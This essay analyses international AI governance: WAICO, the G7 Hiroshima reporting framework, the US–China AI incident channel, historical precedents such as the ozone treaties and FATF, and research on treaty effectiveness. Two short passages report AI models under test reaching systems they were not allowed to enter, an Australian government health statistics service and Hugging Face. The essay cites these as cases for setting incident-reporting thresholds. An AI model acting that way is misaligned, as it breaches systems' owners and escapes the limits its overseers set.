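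The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital technology gap. The need is real, and Geneva's consultations showed that governments care about it. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that an Asian diplomat told Reuters China has been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia with such help. If WAICO trains regulators and engineers in countries that have few of them, it will do something the Bletchley and Seoul declarations did not.

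Sceptics at the July discussion described WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and thought China had delivered more capacity building through its open-source models than through diplomacy. They also said that few African countries took part, but ten of the original 29 signatories are African. Their doubt about commitments has more support. SESEC also warns that members with little technology of their own may adopt Chinese standards by default. This could happen without a Council vote if their training and equipment come mainly from China.

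The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, and the State Department was offering grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up shipments. Several participants in the July discussion feared that WAICO and Pax Silica would divide AI governance into two camps.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

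The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under a reporting framework added later, participating companies answer the same questions, including how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

The Hiroshima framework has an established organisation that collects reports and a common format for them, both of which the Seoul pledges lacked. But participation is voluntary. Companies also describe their own conduct, so a reader can see that a company claims to test for a certain risk, but not how well it does so.

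The framework's sponsors updated it in May 2026, around the time of a G7 digital ministers' meeting, adding new sources of data. Officials are also encouraging wider use of the OECD's existing taxonomy as a shared way to classify AI incidents. This could be the more valuable change, because separate reporting systems cannot produce a reliable total if each counts different events.

A month later, the G7 leaders met at Évian in France and had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. They discussed sharing information about incidents, among other topics. The leaders adopted nine declarations, but Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the Hiroshima process in the leaders' texts. The framework can continue without a mention each year, since the OECD can go on collecting reports. But the leaders missed an opportunity, because they had several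 of the most important developers in the room and could have publicly asked them to report.

Participants in the July discussion complained that outsiders know little about how frontier developers manage risks internally, beyond what the companies publish. They suggested separating what companies should disclose publicly from what they should disclose only to institutions and evaluators. The Hiroshima framework could add a confidential section for the second category. Companies would then have less reason to leave out sensitive details, though the OECD or a national institute would need staff with the expertise to assess them.

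### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first session in September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed.

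The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
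| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference in names may not matter, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and says "super intelligence" instead. But if American officials applied their term only to the most advanced systems, the two governments would disagree about which incidents the channel covers. The Chinese text covers the subject in three sentences, between items on drug enforcement and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo.

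In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's September summary had not mentioned either subject.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026) and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,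 Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An official's spoken account of an agreement is even weaker than a declaration, because each government can later describe the agreement differently.

We know of no public record that the separate exchange promised for November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The governments may have settled some of this in private, but developers and other countries could not plan around rules they had not seen.

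In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Whether the United States would have to tell China about such an incident depends on the threshold for alerts. The model was American, the affected system was Australian, and the harm seems to have been small, but the model went where it should not have gone, which is the behaviour governments worry about. A rule that required an alert only after serious damage would exclude this case, while a rule about models escaping their limits would include it.

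In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche drew a comparison with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He warned that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A channel could prevent that mistake, but only if the officials who receive a message know what it means and whom to call next.

A government also has to learn about an incident before it can report it. In the United States, an executive order from June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, but it rules out mandatory licensing. California's law requires developers to report some incidents to the state. Unless federal officials receive those reports quickly, the United States may have nothing to send through the channel until the news is public.

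China's foreign ministry led one side of the earlier U.S.-China AI talks, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the other, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The new dialogue instead attaches AI to the trade consultations, which gives it a place in meetings that already happen regularly but also makes it one more item in a bargain over tariffs and chips. A dispute about either could interrupt the AI talks.

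Even so, the channel is promising for its purpose, because neither government has to reveal how its models work or accept inspections, and both would benefit from avoiding a false alarm. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stable relations outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold the talks back.

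### Broad membership and control over developers

According to the UN panel, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The two-party channel between them therefore includes the governments with authority over about 90 per cent of that computing power. Only one of the two governments is among WAICO's 37 members. Both belong to the UN, but the General Assembly cannot order either to regulate its companies.

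These figures support using the two-party channel for an urgent safety problem. The broader bodies are still useful, because an AI incident may harm people outside the two countries. Australia, for example, has no seat in the US–China dialogue, and neither government's text requires anyone to warn a third country. The two rivals also might not want to publish evidence that embarrassed them both. A UN panel can publish such evidence, and affected governments can raise it in a Dialogue open to all.

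At the July discussion, one speaker said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks. Participants expected little from the General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

The two governments could base their alert rules on existing definitions and categories. The OECD has an incident taxonomy, which China could borrow from without joining the organization, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. Participants in the July discussion also noted that Chinese AI law uses the same broad risk categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) as the international safety reports. Officials could start with a short list of events that both governments agree to report, name a duty office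 on each side, and test the line with a practice alert.

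## How the cases compare on agenda, secretariat and follow-through

The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents but have not publicly assigned anyone to run it. Several older summits also produced some parts of a mechanism but not others, and comparing them helps show which missing parts mattered. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, similarly asked why governments create institutions for some cross-border resource and environmental problems but not for others that look much the same.

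The table rates seven cases on nine factors. For the four that led to a mechanism, the ratings apply to the time when participants agreed on the first text, and "later" marks a factor that appeared afterwards. For the other three, the ratings cover the whole summit series, so a factor counts even if it appeared late. The last column shows whether a standing body came to steer or check the conduct that creates the risk.

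| Case | Agenda | Technical work first | Body to receive the decision | Staff and money | Dated next step | Cost of staying out or defaulting | Payment for losers | Key actors present | Recent crisis | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | Narrow | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | Later | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ozone, 1985–90 | Narrow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Later | Later | Mostly | Later | Yes |
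| FATF, 1989 | Wide | No | New | Yes | Yes | Later | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| FSB, 2008–09 | Wide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genome editing, 2015–23 | Medium | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Nuclear security, 2010–16 | Narrow | Yes | Partly | No | Until 2016 | No | Some | Mostly | No | No |
| AI, 2023–26 | Narrow, then wide | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | From 2026 | No |

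Some of these ratings are close calls. For example, the Nuclear Security Summits handed work to five existing bodies in 2016 but had no authority over them, so the summits count as having only a partial recipient for their work.

### Factors that fail on their own

The table omits legal force because the cases show that binding law is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mechanism. The FATF and the FSB have no treaty, and the NIH Guidelines were conditions on grants. The Biological Weapons Convention is binding but has no system for checking whether its members comply.

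Staff and money closely match the last column, but almost by definition, since a mechanism must have resources. A better test is whether a body with staff can still fail to affect the risk. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. One, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, coordinates controls on arms and technology exports. It has a secretariat in Vienna, a yearly meeting and two lists of goods that members agree to control. But each government decides how to apply the lists, and every change needs consensus, which has let Russia obstruct updates.

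The START treaties, which cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had by contrast no international secretariat. Each country used its own officials to inspect the other's sites, and a joint commission handled disputes. This worked until relations collapsed over Ukraine, when Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Staff are therefore necessary, but they can work in national agencies, which is encouraging for the US–China incident channel.

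A crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient to produce a mechanism. Asilomar and the FATF had no recent disaster behind them, and the births of edited babies in 2018 did not lead to a body with power over heritable editing. Larger shocks have also failed to produce mechanisms. Defectors revealed in 1989 and 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff, yet the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspections. After 1945 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international organisation a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, but the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat the plan's failure as a warning, and one concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance.

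AI had a smaller shock in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One participant in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the breach made the secrecy around developers' internal safety practices more alarming. But no body in the summit series was responsible for investigating the breach, whereas the G20 leaders in 2008 could give their first tasks to an existing forum.

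Narrow agendas appear both in cases that produced mechanisms and in cases that did not. Bletchley and the Nuclear Security Summits had narrow agendas but created no body to check compliance. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of the Montreal Protocol's success to its clearly defined scope. The FATF, however, began as one item in a long communiqué, and the financial cases suggest that a narrow task matters more than a narrow summit agenda.

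A narrow task can also cause problems in other areas. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) points out that the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to switch to HFCs despite their effect on the climate. A different treaty covered climate change, and nobody had the authority to settle conflicts between the two.

Good technical preparation probably improves the rules a body writes, but it doesn't create the body. An international commission on genome editing wrote detailed conditions for clinical use, yet this thorough preparation did not produce a mechanism. The FATF's experts did most of their work after the leaders had created the task force.

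Penalties usually came later. Universities could not lose grants under the Guidelines until 1976, the ozone treaty had no trade bans until 1987, and the FATF's present lists date from 2010. Negotiators can therefore leave penalties out of the first text if the new body can add them later. Even then, the body may depend on others to act, as the IAEA and the OPCW depend on the UN Security Council for their strongest measures. Russian vetoes there have protected Syria, which continued to use chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013.

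Of the four successes, only the ozone treaties paid countries that stood to lose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists three conditions behind the Montreal Protocol's success: scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives, and economic arrangements for those who would bear the costs. The list fits the treaty of the early 1990s better than the one governments signed in 1987, when the alternatives were still uncertain for many uses and the fund for these payments did not exist.

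Rewards for joining seem to matter when an agreement cannot work without a country that would do better outside it. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA and the OPCW reward members with help for peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry. This can backfire when the help is itself dangerous. Vermeer (2024) writes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, although it also produced many of the controls that governments use today. Sharing advanced AI models as a reward for joining would carry a similar risk.

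All four successes included most of the people or governments that controlled the risk, but so did Bletchley. A reluctant power that attends can also weaken the text. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, cites a report in the *Times* that the United States wanted the Paris statement to leave out existential risk, AI's environmental effects and the United Nations.

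### The combination in every success

Three features occur together in all four successes and in none of the other cases:

- a named body received a specific piece of work;
- that work had a deadline, or a meeting already arranged at which to start it;
- the people who would act on the result already controlled the conduct in question, through grants, licences or national regulation.

Asilomar fits least well because its statement set no deadline, but the NIH committee met immediately afterwards and NIH controlled the grants. In the ozone case, the combination came from the resolution attached to the Vienna Convention, not from the convention's general duties.

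The other cases had one or two of the features at a time. In Seoul, ministers set a date for proposals on severe AI risks but named nobody to write them. The genome editing commission had a specific task and finished it, but no regulator was waiting for its answer. The nuclear case is the most informative because the arrangements changed when the summits ended. While they continued, governments that controlled their own uranium had a deadline to act, and many did. The 2016 action plans set no comparable deadline and went to bodies without that control.

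However, this combination is not always enough. The working group of the Biological Weapons Convention has a specific task, sessions scheduled before a review conference in 2027, and members who can regulate their own laboratories, but it has still not reached an agreement.

The group's consensus rule is one likely reason. In the OPCW, by contrast, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and the accused state cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. The Montreal Protocol's 50 per cent cut was similarly automatic. But consensus cannot be the whole explanation, because the FSB also decides by consensus.

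A leading state may also not want the result. Wasil and colleagues give two American objections to the proposed checks on biological weapons in 2001, neither of which a better timetable would have answered. The objections were that inspectors might expose companies' secrets and that a determined cheat could still hide the work in undeclared facilities.

### Three routes to a mechanism

The four successes followed three different routes.

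| Route | Example | What it requires | Time taken | Open to the AI summits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the text to an existing authority | Asilomar and NIH | A precise text, and an authority with power over those who create the risk | 16 months to the Guidelines | Partly, through national and EU regulators |
| Add rules in stages to a framework | Ozone | A standing meeting of members and a procedure for tightening the rules | Five years from Vienna to London | Hardly, at present |
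| Create a small technical body by communiqué | FATF, FSB | A few governments that control their own regulators, a deadline and borrowed staff | Nine months to the FATF's first report | Yes, if the United States and China both take part |

**Using an existing authority** is the quickest way to get enforceable rules, and the European Union, California and New York have already written Seoul's idea of safety frameworks into theirs. It is less clear who in Washington would receive a summit text. The American testing centre has evaluation agreements with five leading developers, but Tanner and colleagues note that the executive order of June 2026 puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of early access to new models. The order gives the centre's parent agency only a consulting role, and nobody has clarified whether the early access arrangement will connect with the centre's agreements.

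An existing body may also interpret its task too narrowly to help. In 2026 the FSB set out sound practices for the use of AI in finance. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the practices do not set an international standard and that the FSB did not design them for the risks of frontier models. They can help a bank manage its AI suppliers, but they provide no oversight of the suppliers' most dangerous research.

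Governments that do not yet trust each other or understand the risk can start with modest rules and add to them in stages. The IAEA's first inspection rules, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how they grew into extensive and intrusive inspections in an organisation with 178 member states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now supports those inspections, dates from 1968, eleven years after the agency was founded.

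The disadvantage is that agreements can take years. Cihon and colleagues report that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. Progress on new technologies tends to be especially slow when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments. Both conditions apply to AI.

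AI is also changing faster than refrigerants did. The parties to the ozone treaties took 63 months to go from the Vienna Convention to the London Amendment. At the slower rate in the UN panel's report, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every seven months. If that trend continued for 63 months, the tasks would become 512 times as long. Since the United States also rejects global governance of AI, the next summit is unlikely to produce a framework treaty. A US–China list of reportable incidents could still grow in stages without one.

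**Creating a small body by communiqué.** In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues name the FATF as one precedent for an organisation that would set AI safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They expect it to be hard to persuade governments to join, keep up with the technology and keep the scope manageable.

The FATF solved the first of these problems because banks made a bad rating costly. Advanced chips might play a similar role in AI. Vermeer finds that effective controls on technology tend to focus on physical assets, which are easier to monitor than knowledge or software. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stayed out. These restrictions resemble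 the ozone treaty's trade bans. But China would probably see an American-led version as an attempt to hold it back, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Such a scheme could also deepen the divide between rich and poor countries.

Velasco and colleagues call creating a permanent secretariat for the AI summits a "reverse" path, because governments usually create an organisation first and its secretariat then arranges the summits, as with the UN climate convention. The G7 and G20 took an easier version of this path by keeping their own meetings informal and creating a separate body for one job. The AI summits could do the same without first agreeing on who may host or attend.

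Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that solutions will come from smaller expert or regional gatherings and can spread to larger ones later. The FATF's record supports this view, since experts from a small group of countries wrote standards that now apply almost worldwide. The genome editing summits also gathered experts, but their advice did not spread this way. Unlike those experts, the FATF's worked for governments that could change banking law.

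At the Geneva summit in June 2027, this route would require only a short passage in the closing text. Participants could use it to name a government to convene officials from the main AI powers, request a common standard for reporting serious incidents, and set the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates as the deadline. No country would have to accept the result in advance, just as the G7 did not in 1989. The United States and China have already accepted the idea of exchanging information about incidents, so a reporting standard has a better chance than limits on development.

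### What seven cases cannot settle

Nine yes-or-no factors can combine in 512 ways, and seven cases can display at most seven of them, so it is easy to find a pattern by accident. If each factor had no effect and was present at random in three quarters of cases, an average of about 0.5 of the 84 possible trios of factors would still occur together in all four successes and in none of the other three cases. Anyone who rates the cases already knowing how they ended is even more likely to find such a trio. The case histories are better evidence for the combination, because they show officials doing their assigned work in time for the meeting at which it was due.

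The choice of cases is also a problem, because successes attract more study than failures. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for example, looks for models in nuclear safety, climate change, trade and public health, all fields where governments built institutions. Many task forces with a clear job and a deadline have probably met, reported and disappeared without anyone writing their history. Including them would make the combination look less reliable.

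The factors also tend to occur together. Governments that badly want a result send officials with real authority, set an early date and provide the money. The combination may therefore partly reflect their determination, and reluctant governments might copy the wording without getting the same result.

Creating a body is also different from reducing a risk. In a survey of research on international environmental agreements, Levy, Young and Zürn describe how scholars moved from asking how these agreements form to asking what makes them effective. The table covers only formation, so it counts the FATF as a success even though nobody has shown that money laundering has fallen.

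Finally, the cases have had unequal time to develop. London came five years after Vienna, while only three years had passed since Bletchley by November 2026. But most of the successes were further along after three years. Three years after Vienna, governments had signed the Montreal Protocol with its timetable of cuts. Three years after the Washington summit, the FSB had published its first list of very large banks, and NIH needed less than half that time to issue its Guidelines. After three years, the AI series had testing institutes, a scientific report and voluntary pledges. A late success is still possible, since the FATF took 21 years to reach its present lists. But the FATF was a standing body that worked throughout those years, and the genome editing summits still have no such body eleven years after the first one.

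## Whether summit design or state interests explains the outcome

The features that successful summits share may result from cooperation that was already likely, rather than cause it. On this view, states build mechanisms where their interests would have led them to cooperate anyway.

### Treaties that ask for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the best-known version of this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They were replying to what they call the managerial school, a group of scholars who had found that states keep most of their treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations. These scholars blame most violations on ambiguous wording, weak administration or economic shocks, and recommend better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more information about what members do.

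Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but doubt that we can learn much from this. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Her district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than a rival district's. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose what they commit to, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

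Downs and colleagues call the missing measure depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. Each can punish cheating by returning to high tariffs for a time. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently can sustain a cut of no more than about 37 per cent.

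Downs and colleagues draw some of their evidence from arms control. The SALT II treaty of 1979 let the American and Soviet nuclear stockpiles grow by 50 to 70 per cent, much as both governments had planned. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s required more, and Japan broke it systematically and often secretly. Downs and colleagues concede that the START treaty cut the warheads it covered by 40 per cent with little enforcement. They respond that the Soviet system was collapsing, so some of the cut may have happened without the treaty. That is plausible, but it shows how hard the argument is to refute, because a sceptic can reclassify almost any deep treaty that works without enforcement as a shallow one.

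They also count the Montreal Protocol as shallow, noting that most cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified it. They cite an early paper by Scott Barrett, whose later book gave the treaty's trade restrictions much more credit. "Shallow" describes the American position in 1987 fairly well, but not the later shutdown of CFC production in Russia and China.

The state-interests argument is that the United States had a competitive reason to want the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), but neither Washington nor Beijing wants outsiders to inspect its AI developers. On this view, that is why the AI summits produce declarations, and a better agenda would not have changed the outcome.

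### What design can still change

Downs and colleagues give design some role, since the better enforcement they want has to be written into an agreement. In one of their cases, a change of rules succeeded although interests had changed much less. From 1954, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers exceeded the limit by at least three times, and sometimes thirty. In 1978 governments began requiring separate tanks for ballast, the water that steadies an empty ship. Port officials could check a tanker's certificate and detain a ship without one, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

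American pressure after a series of tanker accidents helped bring about the new rule, so state interests partly explain why governments adopted it, but not why it worked so much better than a limit on discharges that nobody could observe.

In the ozone case too, the founders' interests explain why the treaty had trade rules, and those rules help to explain why less willing countries joined. The states that write a penalty for staying out are usually those that gain from the agreement, and the penalty is meant to influence others. A penalty like the one in the ten-state example can therefore affect who joins, even if the states that wrote it already meant to join.

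Procedures can also change what governments and companies believe their interests are. For example, DuPont decided in March 1988 to stop making CFCs. Its factories and customers had not changed, but a scientific panel's findings had given it better information about where its business was heading.

International bodies also take on work their founders did not plan. The G7 leaders of 1989 asked the FATF for one report on drug money, and it now also grades countries on how well they counter terrorist financing. State interests in 1989 cannot explain much of that expansion. But member governments approved each extension, and they can take powers back. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced an older trade agreement in 1995, it ended the losing side's power to block a ruling. In December 2019 its appeals body stopped working because the United States had refused to approve new judges.

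### Measuring what treaties do

Larger samples may not settle the dispute, because they have the same problem. The states that join a treaty differ from those that do not, often in ways researchers cannot observe.

Political scientists have debated this question using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Countries that accept the article mostly comply. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether they comply because of the promise or because of the conditions that led them to sign. She concluded that the promise added little. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) objected to her statistical method and to treating the two explanations as alternatives, since a treaty can both select willing states and hold them to their word.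 They are right that evidence of selection does not rule out constraint, but it does mean that a high compliance rate proves neither. Simmons later described the methods for separating selection from constraint as "highly imperfect".

Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how often these methods mislead. They repeated 94 analyses from 16 published studies of subjects with little or no connection to trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. To each analysis they added one variable, membership of the WTO or its predecessor, which served as a placebo does in a drug trial. At the usual threshold, chance alone should have produced nine or ten significant results, but membership appeared to matter in about 34 per cent of the tests.

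A few of these links could be real, since trade affects many parts of life. Chaudoin and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with a treaty on trade in endangered species and found a similar rate of false positives. In one test, the wildlife treaty appeared to reduce infant mortality by 8.1 per cent. The usual statistical corrections did not solve the problem and sometimes created new false results.

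This is a reason for caution about the broadest study of treaty effects, published in 2022 by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who reviewed 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the findings for policymakers. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable intended effects, and a few may have done harm. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, showed promise of making treaties more effective. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

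The result on enforcement is what Downs and colleagues would predict. But states that accept sanctions in advance may be those that expect to comply, so the provisions could also reflect state interests rather than cause compliance. The positive result for trade is also uncertain. Two of the largest benefits in the review were lower child labour and easier migration in countries that joined the WTO's predecessor. Trade could plausibly affect both, but Chaudoin and colleagues found that membership of the same organisation also seems to affect many outcomes that it should have no influence on.

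To pool outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty. A small effect in a large dataset can therefore score as high as a large effect in a small one. A treaty may also show no measurable effect because nobody has studied it well. We would not conclude from the review that the ozone treaties failed. It is better evidence against the assumption that a legally binding text, or a reporting system on its own, will usually change what governments do.

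Negotiations with more participants also tended to produce weaker treaties, probably because drafters had to satisfy more governments. Treaties from economic organisations such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those from United Nations agencies did not. These findings are not independent, because small groups often negotiate about money and large ones about rights or the environment. They are consistent with the FATF's beginnings in a small group, but they do not show that any particular summit would have produced a mechanism if it had had fewer participants.

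### How well the G7 and G20 keep their promises

Research groups at the University of Toronto provide the main evidence on whether leaders keep the commitments in summit communiqués, which are not treaties. After each G7 or G20 summit, the researchers select some of the commitments and score every member on each. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The researchers usually convert the average to a percentage, with −1 as 0 per cent and +1 as 100 per cent. Over the years the G20 has averaged roughly 70 per cent and the G7 somewhat more.

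These percentages overstate compliance. If 9 of 20 members comply fully with a commitment, 10 comply partly and 1 does nothing, the average is +0.4, which converts to 70 per cent, although fewer than half the members did what they promised. A government that only starts work on every commitment scores 50 per cent. The scores also give credit for policies that a government had planned before the summit, so they measure whether governments did what they said, not whether the summit influenced them. Leaders can also raise their scores by promising less.

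An older assessment was less generous, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the method. In *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989* (1992), George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels scored the economic promises of the early summits at about 0.3 on average, where 1 meant full delivery.

In *Making G8 Leaders Deliver* (2007), the Toronto researchers Kirton, Roudev and Sunderland also examined whether the wording of health commitments from 1996 to 2006 affected compliance. They advised leaders to define their commitments better, set a one-year deadline and seek the World Health Organization's support. This fits the case histories, where having a date and a body to do the work often coincided with results. But leaders choose which promises get a deadline, and they have reason to choose those that officials have nearly finished. A numerical target creates the opposite problem because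 it makes failure easier to see, so a precise promise can score worse than a vague one even if it led to more action.

A convincing test would need deadlines that did not depend on how easy each promise was to keep. Governments don't set deadlines at random, but researchers could at least compare similar promises whose deadlines changed for unrelated reasons, such as an election that moved the next summit.

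### Organisations that exist but do little

Vabulas and Snidal's data on informal bodies include groups with a shared purpose, identifiable member states and regular meetings. The data cannot show how often members act between meetings, or whether governments chose the informal form for control or for speed.

Creating a formal organisation does not guarantee that it will be active either. Julia Gray, in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), examined international economic organisations and judged about 52 per cent to be functioning. About 10 per cent were essentially dead, and 38 per cent were "zombies", which keep operating without making progress on their mandates. Many of the zombies would look successful if measured by headquarters and staff. The interest-based view can explain them easily, since governments get credit for founding an organisation and then have little reason to let it work.

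Gray found that organisations were more likely to remain active if they had autonomy and could attract good staff, which depends partly on whether people want to live where the secretariat is. Location helps separate the effect of design from that of state interests because it is less closely tied to members' enthusiasm than a budget is. The separation is imperfect, since governments that care about an organisation may also put it in a more attractive city.

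Ranjit Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) studied performance more directly, using donor governments' evaluations of several dozen organisations. Organisations that were more independent of member states tended to perform better. Lall argues that governments do more damage by using organisations for narrow national ends than officials do by pursuing their own. Independence came from alliances with outside partners, such as non-governmental organisations and businesses, and from technical work that governments found hard to direct. Founding documents did not guarantee it.

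This weakens the case for fixing the AI summits by writing a good charter for a secretariat. It is more encouraging for highly technical bodies such as the network of AI testing institutes, though the American institute's recent troubles show that expertise does not always protect a body from its own government. The evaluations also reflect what rich donors value, and a well-run organisation may more easily win partners and independence. Both studies suggest that what happens after an organisation is founded matters at least as much as its original design.

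### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who plays under which rules. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg designed two experiments, modeled on climate change, that are closely relevant to summits.

In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Each student had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each player €0.05. If the group's total contribution stayed below a threshold, a "catastrophe" cost each player €15.

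If the players know that the threshold is 150 chips and each plans to contribute 15, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15, so it pays to contribute if the others do. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who contributes it. With the ordinary return of €0.05, that player gets back €0.20 for an expensive chip that costs €1. The whole group gains €2, but each player does better by letting someone else pay.

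The students behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided catastrophe, even when they were unsure how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed in groups that did not know where the threshold was. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty and found that behaviour changed sharply around a dividing line. With the 2012 payoffs, the line would fall where the possible thresholds span about 16 chips, because at that range a chip returns roughly the €1 it costs.

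*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, though often not enough to avoid the danger.

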